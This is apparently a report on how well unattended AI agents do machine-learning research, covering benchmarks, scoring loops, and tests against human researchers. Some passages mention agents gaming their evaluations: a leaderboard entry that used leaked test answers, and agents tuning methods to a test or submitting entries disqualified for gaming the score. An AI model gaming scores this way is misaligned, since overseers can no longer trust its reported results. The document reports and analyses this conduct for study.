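ResearchArena's agents had to choose a question and design a fair test of it. Most of their failures were in the experiments. ScientistTwo received the question, the test and a score to beat, so it could measure whether each idea helped. It also spent about 400 times as much per paper, used newer models, and dropped the 21 attempts that did not beat the original. An agent can be good at improving a published method but poor at designing a study when given only a topic.

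The two studies share only one measure, the Stanford reviewer's scale, and on it Claude Code's $9 papers and ScientistTwo's are just a quarter of a point apart. Neither study shows how much of ScientistTwo's success came from the starting point, the budget or the models. To find out, someone would have to run ScientistTwo from a topic alone, or give ResearchArena's agents a published paper and a few thousand dollars.

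Nam and colleagues have put all 86 of ScientistTwo's papers on the project's website, but no group outside Google seems to have published a check of them so far, like the one that showed the 87 benchmarks were really 20.

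## How do unattended agents score on machine-learning benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The designers choose the problem, supply the data and decide what counts as success. The agent works alone on a separate computer until it submits something or runs out of time. A program usually calculates the score, so the result does not depend on how convincing a manuscript sounds.

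Such a test covers only part of the operator's work. It measures execution well, and it measures feedback to some extent because the agent has to judge which of its attempts to submit. It hardly measures the choice of questions, since the designers have already decided the problem is worth solving.

Some benchmarks ask for a good model for a given purpose, others for a reproduction of a published result or a better method. They also differ in how much the agent can find out about its score before it submits:

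| Benchmark | Tasks | Limit per run | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions | 24 hours | Whether its file has the right format |
| PostTrainBench | 28 combinations of model and test | 10 hours | Its score on the real test, at any time |
| ResearchGym | 5 papers, 39 sub-tasks | 12 hours, $10 in model charges | Its score, from the grading script |
| MLS-Bench | 140 research problems | 20 actions | The results of up to three tests |

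In MLE-bench, the agent has to set aside some of its data to test its work, as a researcher would. In PostTrainBench, it can try several versions on the real test and keep the best, which favours versions that score well by chance.

### Medals on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website that hosts competitions in which people build models to make predictions from a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past competitions into tests for agents, including one on how fast mRNA vaccines degrade and another on reading ancient scrolls. The agent gets the description and the data, and submits a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so in those cases the researchers made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it.

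A program scores the file and looks up where that score would have ranked among the human teams. The medal rules are Kaggle's own:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams + 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams + 0.2% |

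In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 200 win at least bronze and the top 14 win gold. With 50 teams, 20th place is enough for bronze. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions, so a perfect score would be extraordinary for a person. However, the agents have an advantage over the original teams because they can use techniques invented after the competition ended.

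At the launch in October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a wrapper that searches a tree of programs much as version 2 of the AI Scientist does. It won medals in 16.9% of attempts. In about 17% of them it didn't submit a valid file, although it had a tool for checking the format.

Scores have risen quickly since then. These are from the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, which groups the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need for a sensible solution:

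| System | Date | Under 2 hours (22) | 2 to 10 hours (38) | Over 10 hours (15) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| MLEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Disarray with four models | February 2026 | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

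The leaderboard marks Disarray's score because its developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files reveal the answers. In one, the task is to predict whether people who ask strangers for a free pizza will get one, and the data include a field for the giver's name. Four competitions out of 75 account for 5.3 percentage points, so without them Disarray would still score at least 72.4%. It would still be well ahead of MLEvolve unless there are other, unlisted leaks.

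The easiest group has little room left for improvement. In three of its 22 competitions, human scores are so close that a tiny difference can decide the medal.

### Against experts on the same clock

Kaggle's leaderboards show what people achieved over a whole competition. *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), from METR, instead compares people and agents over the same number of hours. It has seven research-engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

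| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents score four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts are slightly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts score twice as high as the best agents |

Agents write code quickly and get some improvement almost at once, while a human expert may spend the first two hours reading. With more time, the experts kept improving and the agents gained less, so whether agents beat experts on RE-Bench depends on the time limit. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the time at which experts overtook them is out of date, but newer agents have also levelled off before their time ran out. METR later combined RE-Bench with other tasks to study how long a task agents can complete.

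### Training small language models

A base model is a language model that has had only its main training. It can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so companies train it further to make it a useful assistant. This further training is called post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can do it. In each run, an agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the score of one of four small base models on one of seven tests. The agent gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the internet. The human reference is the post-trained version of each model that its maker released.

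In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the model Gemma-3-4B at writing short Python functions. Gemma initially scored 0%. The agent downloaded about 203,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched test problems. Training timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then used 30,000 and reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model charges.

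The published score combines all seven tests. Rank and colleagues first average the results on each test over the four small models. They then give each test a weight proportional to

1 ÷ (score of the official models − score of the base models),

so that tests on which official post-training brings smaller gains count for more. For function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formatted request to a tool, this is 1 ÷ (85.0 − 1.5) ≈ 0.0120. The seven values add up to 0.1606, so the weight is 0.0120 ÷ 0.1606 ≈ 0.075. This is the full calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the paper, with all scores in percent:

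| Test | Weight | Base models | Base models with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Weight × Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.2265 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 1.13 |
| Creative writing | 0.0904 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 0.71 |
| Function calling | 0.0746 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 5.66 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.2246 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 5.73 |
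| School maths | 0.0936 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 3.84 |
| Health advice | 0.1841 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 3.46 |
| Python functions | 0.1061 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 2.62 |
| **Weighted average** | | **7.5** | **18.1** | **23.2** | **51.1** | |

The last column adds up to 23.15, which matches the published 23.2% apart from rounding.

Opus 4.6 therefore tripled the base models' score, but the gain is less impressive when broken down by test. On the science test, which contributes most to the total, the trained models got 25.5%, about what random guessing would give. The base models had scored below chance because they often answered in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raises the base models' overall score to 18.1%. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure comes entirely from the function-calling test. On the other six tests combined,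 the trained models earned 17.5 points and the base models with examples earned 18.0.

Function calling is also where agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent only had to do well on one test, while Google was building an all-round assistant.

Progress was still fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April 2026, according to the changelog on the benchmark's website, *PostTrainBench*.

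Many agents stopped long before the ten hours were up, some after two or three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark in *PostTrainBench* as allowing no human interaction. The website nevertheless has separate entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early. Those runs were not unattended, although the person added no ideas.

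### Reproducing published results

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent can get other people's research code to run. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code and data without instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the experiments and answer questions about the output. The best agent at launch got 21% of these tasks right. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code later reached 95%, after the benchmark's creators corrected errors in the automatic grading, and they declared the benchmark solved in December 2025.

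*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can repeat the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. The agent gets the text of each paper but has to write the code itself. Because there is no single number to check, the researchers worked with the papers' authors to break each paper down into a tree of requirements. Each tree divides the paper into experiments, then parts of experiments, and finally small requirements that a language model marks as met or not met. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these small requirements in total. At each higher level, the score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

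Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 2 and a minor one with weight 1. The main experiment has three equal leaves: the code implements the method, the code runs, and the results match the paper. An agent that satisfies only the first two and skips the minor experiment scores

(2 × ⅔ + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 44%.

PaperBench gives partial credit for useful work towards reproducing a paper, so an agent can get nearly half marks without reproducing anything. Its scores are therefore not the share of papers that an agent can reproduce. The best agent at launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. People with PhD-level training in machine learning tried three of the papers and reached 41% after 48 hours.

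### Beating a published method

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) asks agents to invent a method instead of reproducing one from a paper's description. The researchers took five prominent papers from 2025 and removed each paper's method, but kept the data, the evaluation code and the older methods used for comparison. The best older method is the baseline, and the removed method shows what people achieved. To check each setup, the researchers put the removed method back and confirmed that it gave roughly the published scores.

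GPT-5, in a simple loop, had three runs at each paper. These are its results on the main sub-tasks, where higher is better throughout:

| Problem | Average of three runs | Best run | Baseline | Authors' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens (F1 score) | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
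| Finding the text that matches an image (recall) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, measure A | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Explaining time-series predictions, measure Z | 0.337 | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reinforcement learning (reward) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one run out of 15 beat the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues present it as better than the authors' own method, with a normalised score of 1.07. This is the average of two ratios:

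(0.589 ÷ 0.463 + 0.525 ÷ 0.602) ÷ 2 = (1.272 + 0.872) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.07.

The run was far ahead on measure A but scored below even the baseline on measure Z, so it did not clearly beat the human method overall.

Ratios of this kind can also make a failure look like a near success. The best run on learning new classes reached 91% of the authors' accuracy, but the baseline, whose code the agent already had, reached 99%.

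The agent's main bottleneck was execution. The researchers gave it a short description of the original paper's idea to test whether it lacked good ideas, but it still did not beat the baselines. On the reinforcement-learning problem, it planned to train a model to generate artificial experience, but its program never generated any. Another 12 hours and $10 did not help either, and progress usually levelled off after about nine hours.

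The agent's ideas varied little, though. In more than 20 runs on learning new classes, it always combined small add-on networks with a penalty for changing important weights. Codex, another wrapper, completed 63% of the sub-tasks, compared with 26.5% for the simple loop, but beating the baselines remained difficult. The researchers also tried version 2 of the AI Scientist, which performed poorly.

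### Inventing methods that carry over

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests each new method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, because a method that works well on one dataset may be useless on another. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as the rule that updates a network's weights. The rest of the program is locked, and a limit on model size stops the agent from winning with a bigger network.

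Every task includes the code of at least three strong human methods, which also define the scale. If *x* is the agent's result, let

*u* = (*x* − worst human method) ÷ (best human method − worst human method).

For measures without a natural maximum, the score is then

100 × (3ᵘ − 1) ÷ (3ᵘ + 1).

An agent scores 0 for matching the worst human method, 50 for matching the best, and 80 for landing twice as far above the worst as the best does. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results for the different settings, which lowers the score for uneven performance. Scores of 60, 60 and 10 give 33, whereas an ordinary average would give 43.

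| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | – | 42.6 |

The human score is below 50 because the same method does not win in every setting. An agent that copied the best human method unchanged would have scored about 42.6, beating every agent in the table, but the instructions were to invent something new.

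Agents beat the human methods in some fields, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.6 scored higher in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, and in optimisation and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead in deep learning. The comparison also favours the human methods, which were selected from many people's attempts over years, while the agents had three tests per task.

Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown. The agents rarely proposed new mechanisms, and when they did, they usually didn't explain why the mechanisms should work. Lyu and colleagues also ran the tasks with a prompt that told agents to tune methods instead of inventing them. The weaker models did better with this prompt, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same either way. Web search, textbook material and detailed explanations of the human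 methods helped only modestly.

Three smaller benchmarks have similar aims. *FML-bench* (2025) tested agents on eight basic machine-learning problems and found that they did better when they explored a wide range of ideas. *InnovatorBench* (2025) has 20 tasks from language-model research, such as filtering training data and designing rewards. *InnoGym* (2025) scores a solution on how well it performs and how much it differs from known ones.

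### What weakens the scores

A model may have seen solutions to a benchmark's tasks during training. The MLE-bench competitions are over, and successful code for many of them is online. Chan and colleagues compare each agent's code with 50 public solutions and disqualify it if the similarity is above 60%. This catches copied code, but not new code based on a winning approach that the model learned in training. ResearchGym's papers probably appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, and the researchers blocked 160 web addresses related to them. The publication dates offer less protection with newer models, which may have been trained on all five papers. MLS-Bench has a more lasting safeguard because the strongest method the researchers could reproduce is already among the human methods, so an agent gains little by reproducing it from training.

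Developers can also report the best of several attempts. If an agent wins *c* medals in *n* runs of a competition, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs has a medal is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With 2 medals in 16 runs, a single attempt succeeds 12.5% of the time, but eight attempts succeed with a probability of 1 − 3,003 ÷ 12,870 ≈ 77%. Over all the competitions, eight attempts raised o1-preview's score from 16.9% to 34.1%. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight files is the good one, and in MLE-bench the agent never sees the score that would settle this.

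Full benchmarks are expensive, so developers often run only part of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues list a cost of about $466 for PaperBench and $4 for CORE-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* covers 30 of the 75 Kaggle competitions and 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in six of seven competitions (85.7%), a rate that would top the leaderboard. The developers chose all seven from the easiest group, though they included some that earlier agents had found hard, and ran each once. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to over 99%.

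Differences in computing power make rankings harder to interpret. Entries on the MLE-bench leaderboard ran for 12 to 36 hours, and Disarray combined four models while MLEvolve mainly used one. In PostTrainBench, the official models' developers could use thousands of chip-hours, while the agents had ten.

Finally, the tasks are tidier than real research. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 competitions, and Garikaparthi and colleagues from 1,387 papers. Both kept only problems with usable data and a clear measure of success, and ResearchGym also required that the experiments fit on a single chip. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Lyu and colleagues tested agents on this with five tasks about training language models. Instead of three full-size tests, the agents got a computing budget that they could divide among up to 20 smaller or larger experiments before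 their final submission. Only GPT-5.4 did better than with the fixed tests, and the other four models did worse.

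## What have loops achieved where code can score every attempt?

A verifier can replace human feedback during a run if a number or a yes-or-no check can measure success. A person decides what counts as better once, when choosing the check, and the loop can then make hundreds of attempts without human input. In 2025 and 2026, such loops sped up the training of small language models, found new algorithms and outperformed researchers on some narrowly defined problems in AI safety.

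### One file and one number

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a very simple example in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026) explains in *autoresearch*, three files matter. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains a small language model and the code that trains it. A person edits `program.md`, the agent's instructions. Neither of them touches `prepare.py`, which supplies the data and calculates the score. In outline:

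```
best = train_and_score(code)                  # 5 minutes of training
while True:
    new_code = agent(instructions, code, log)
    score    = train_and_score(new_code)      # 5 minutes again
    log      = log + describe(new_code, score)
    if score < best:
        code, best = new_code, score          # keep

# otherwise discard
```

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Better predictions need fewer bits, so a lower score is better. The agent gets about 12 scores an hour, or about 100 overnight.

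Karpathy left an agent running for two days. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

Some critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. On Hacker News, one user argued that a standard search would have found most of the changes much faster. Karpathy answered there that a later round had cut training time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, partly by adding new components to the model. The agent wrote and tested the new code, but before that round Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest.

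Naihin and Fallah (2026), in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, tested how much an agent gains from seeing its earlier results. They gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, 50 attempts at Karpathy's task with this information and 50 without it:

| | Average bits per byte | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1.056 | – |
| 50 attempts without earlier results | 1.122 | 1.032 |
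| 50 attempts with earlier results | 1.066 | 1.038 |

The average attempt made the program worse in both cases. Seeing earlier results improved the average but not the best attempt, and a loop that keeps only improvements depends on the best attempt. In an extreme case, only 4 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 50 attempts succeeded, but one reached 1.009, the best score in the study. Naihin and Fallah call that score a probable lucky outlier. The attempts in their study also always started from the original program, while Karpathy's agent built on its earlier successes.

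### A population of programs

Autoresearch keeps only one version of the program. It can get stuck if every small change makes that version worse, even when a very different program would do better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, keeps a whole population of programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores attempts. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

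1. It picks some of the better programs from the population.
2. A language model writes variations on them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the variations.
4. The best correct ones join the population.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system preserves variety, for example by evolving separate groups of programs side by side. A program that is not yet the best can therefore survive and lead to a better one later.

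One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's method from 1969, applied twice, needs 49. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new "hardness of approximation" results, which show that even a nearly optimal solution to certain problems is hard to compute. One is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places.

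### Proof checkers

In mathematics, the verifier can be a proof checker. Someone states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms or rejects each step of a proposed proof. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that settled problem 728 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Kevin Barreto operated the two systems, and they needed some feedback after a first attempt. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated, so a person has to decide whether the statement matches the intended problem. In this case, people had to work out what Erdős had probably meant, because his wording was ambiguous.

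### Supervising a stronger model

Future AI systems may be more capable than the people who train them, who would then have to teach with flawed feedback. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on a small version of this problem. A weak language model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and the aim is to make the strong model better than its teacher. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score is

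(performance of the student − performance of the teacher) ÷ (performance with correct labels − performance of the teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents shared their findings on a forum, worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.75, kept only half of the training examples, favouring those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples. It measured similarity using the strong model's internal representations.

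The agents worked far more hours than the researchers and could check their score any number of times, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Results on new data are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no measurable improvement.

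People had also given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing the weight of the training examples. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, calls proposing directions the only meaningful human role in the research, but people also chose the problem and how to score it, built datasets that were hard to exploit, and disqualified entries that gamed the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation.

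### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents share credit with people for four of the records. METR rated none of the four as involving a deep idea, but found them similar to many recent human records. One of the agents, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

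Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, tried a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights) and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by two agents over two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 got training down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

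The agents had help from people, who stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but also to restart an agent or enforce the rules. The agents could also read other contestants' proposals online, and Opus based its best entry partly on them. When Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on their own, without internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. By then, the latest human claim was 2,600 steps, well below the agents' record from May.

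| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final result | Length of run | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

These are the best runs. For most models, the company started at least three runs and continued the most promising one after about a day. The models had similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, and differed mainly in how carefully they experimented. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result, even when their own bug had caused it. Stronger models repeated experiments that had borderline results and removed components that had stopped helping.

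In July, METR (2026) compared agents with people at the same cost, using the original contest. From interviews with two contestants and other estimates, METR put the price of a 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then looked for each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would have achieved the same improvement. In six runs, the horizon ranged from nothing to about $3,000, which corresponds to a gain of

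$3,000 ÷ $2,500 per 1% ≈ 1.2%.

With larger budgets, people achieved more than the agents for the same money. Most of the agents' costs came from running the experiments, and METR suspects its setup was inefficient.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to invent training methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

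Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not worked with. The methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models too.

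For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model charges, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and it does not show whose ideas are better. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The researchers might have fixed this with a second try. In a separate test, 30 agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that started without one.

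The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. On an automated test of all ten behaviours, Sonnet's best attempt scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

### Why cheap, frequent and exact scores help

In Karpathy's run, one experiment in 35 helped. Each took five minutes, so the loop found a useful change about every three hours. If a person had to spend a working day judging each attempt, finding one useful change would take seven weeks. Scoring attempts quickly with code makes it practical to use a model whose ideas are mostly bad, as long as it occasionally has a good one.

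Frequent scores also stop mistakes from piling up. The 2023 loops often built on an early error for the rest of the run. Autoresearch scores every change separately and goes back to the previous version if the change did not help. If it made twenty changes before each score, it could keep a bad change because the good ones improved the overall score.

All this depends on the score being accurate. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so a useless change can look like an improvement. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, the target for the model's error was 3.28, but an entry counted only if its average over eight runs was below 3.27859. A program exactly at the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. If the results follow a bell curve, single runs therefore have a standard deviation of about

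(3.28 − 3.27859) × √8 ÷ 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

Suppose a loop tries 100 useless changes and runs each once. On average, the best will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the original, an apparent gain of 0.003. A loop that relies on single runs would keep that change. METR saw this with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which seemed to make steady progress on the speedrun. When METR reran their final programs, the gains disappeared. A proof checker does not have this problem, because it gives the same answer every time.

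### What people decide when they choose the score

A loop can only optimise for what its score measures. In autoresearch, the five-minute limit favours models that learn quickly. Naihin and Fallah found that the agents' main discovery was to use a smaller model to fit in more training steps. Someone with a week of computing time might want a very different model.

Finding a good score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules led the system to valid solutions. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some research may have no suitable score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn which hypotheses are worth testing, or what evidence would settle a question,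 by improving a score.

Even a carefully designed score can miss side effects. In Chen and colleagues' study, the check on general abilities used samples so small that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The best methods for all ten behaviours passed this check, even though they made the models worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points.

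## Can an unattended agent answer an open research question?

In three tests from the second half of 2026, unattended agents did not meet the testers' standard for open research questions. A question is open when nobody has told the agent how to answer it. Often it is also unclear what a good answer would look like, whereas for Karpathy's agent a good answer was a lower number.

### Questions from unpublished papers

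Kirgis and colleagues devised a method they call a *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and the agent works on it without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

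Ordinary peer review is a less reliable measure. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The "Personas" paper asks whether one can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.
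- The "TabPFN" paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. They work from a set of labelled examples without further training. If new data differ from the examples, the predictions can get worse without any warning. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model charges and additional credit for graphics chips. It ran in OpenClaw, an open-source wrapper, with full access to the web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time and hand tasks to subagents, other copies of the model with their own instructions. It could also get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside tools.

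The graders rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no internal signal could. Nguyen called this "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

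David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, could see no principle behind its choice of traits, which were formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. A model could do well on this test just by learning the vocabulary of its training text.

The work had some value. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who also noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The Personas agent also found that training a model on the style of harmful answers alone did not make it misbehave more widely, which Africa found surprising.

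### The engineering and the interventions

The agents handled the practical side of research almost entirely by themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, obtained outside reviews through a browser and an email account, and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Neither run got stuck on errors it could not resolve, though this had often happened to the 2023 loops and nine of eleven collaborators had predicted it would happen here.

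Beyond setting up accounts and credentials, people stepped in only for the bug fix, the extra day and the more readable draft mentioned earlier. The OpenClaw bug crashed sessions with Anthropic's models. After each crash, the researchers' patch restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some context each time. The agents got the extra day after submitting drafts, which their own reviewer rated "weak reject", and plans for what they would do with more time.

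None of these interventions supplied a research idea, but a person did part of the operator's job by giving the agents an extra day to continue work they had declared finished.

### Five failures

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two members of the team, report in their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs and found five recurring failures.

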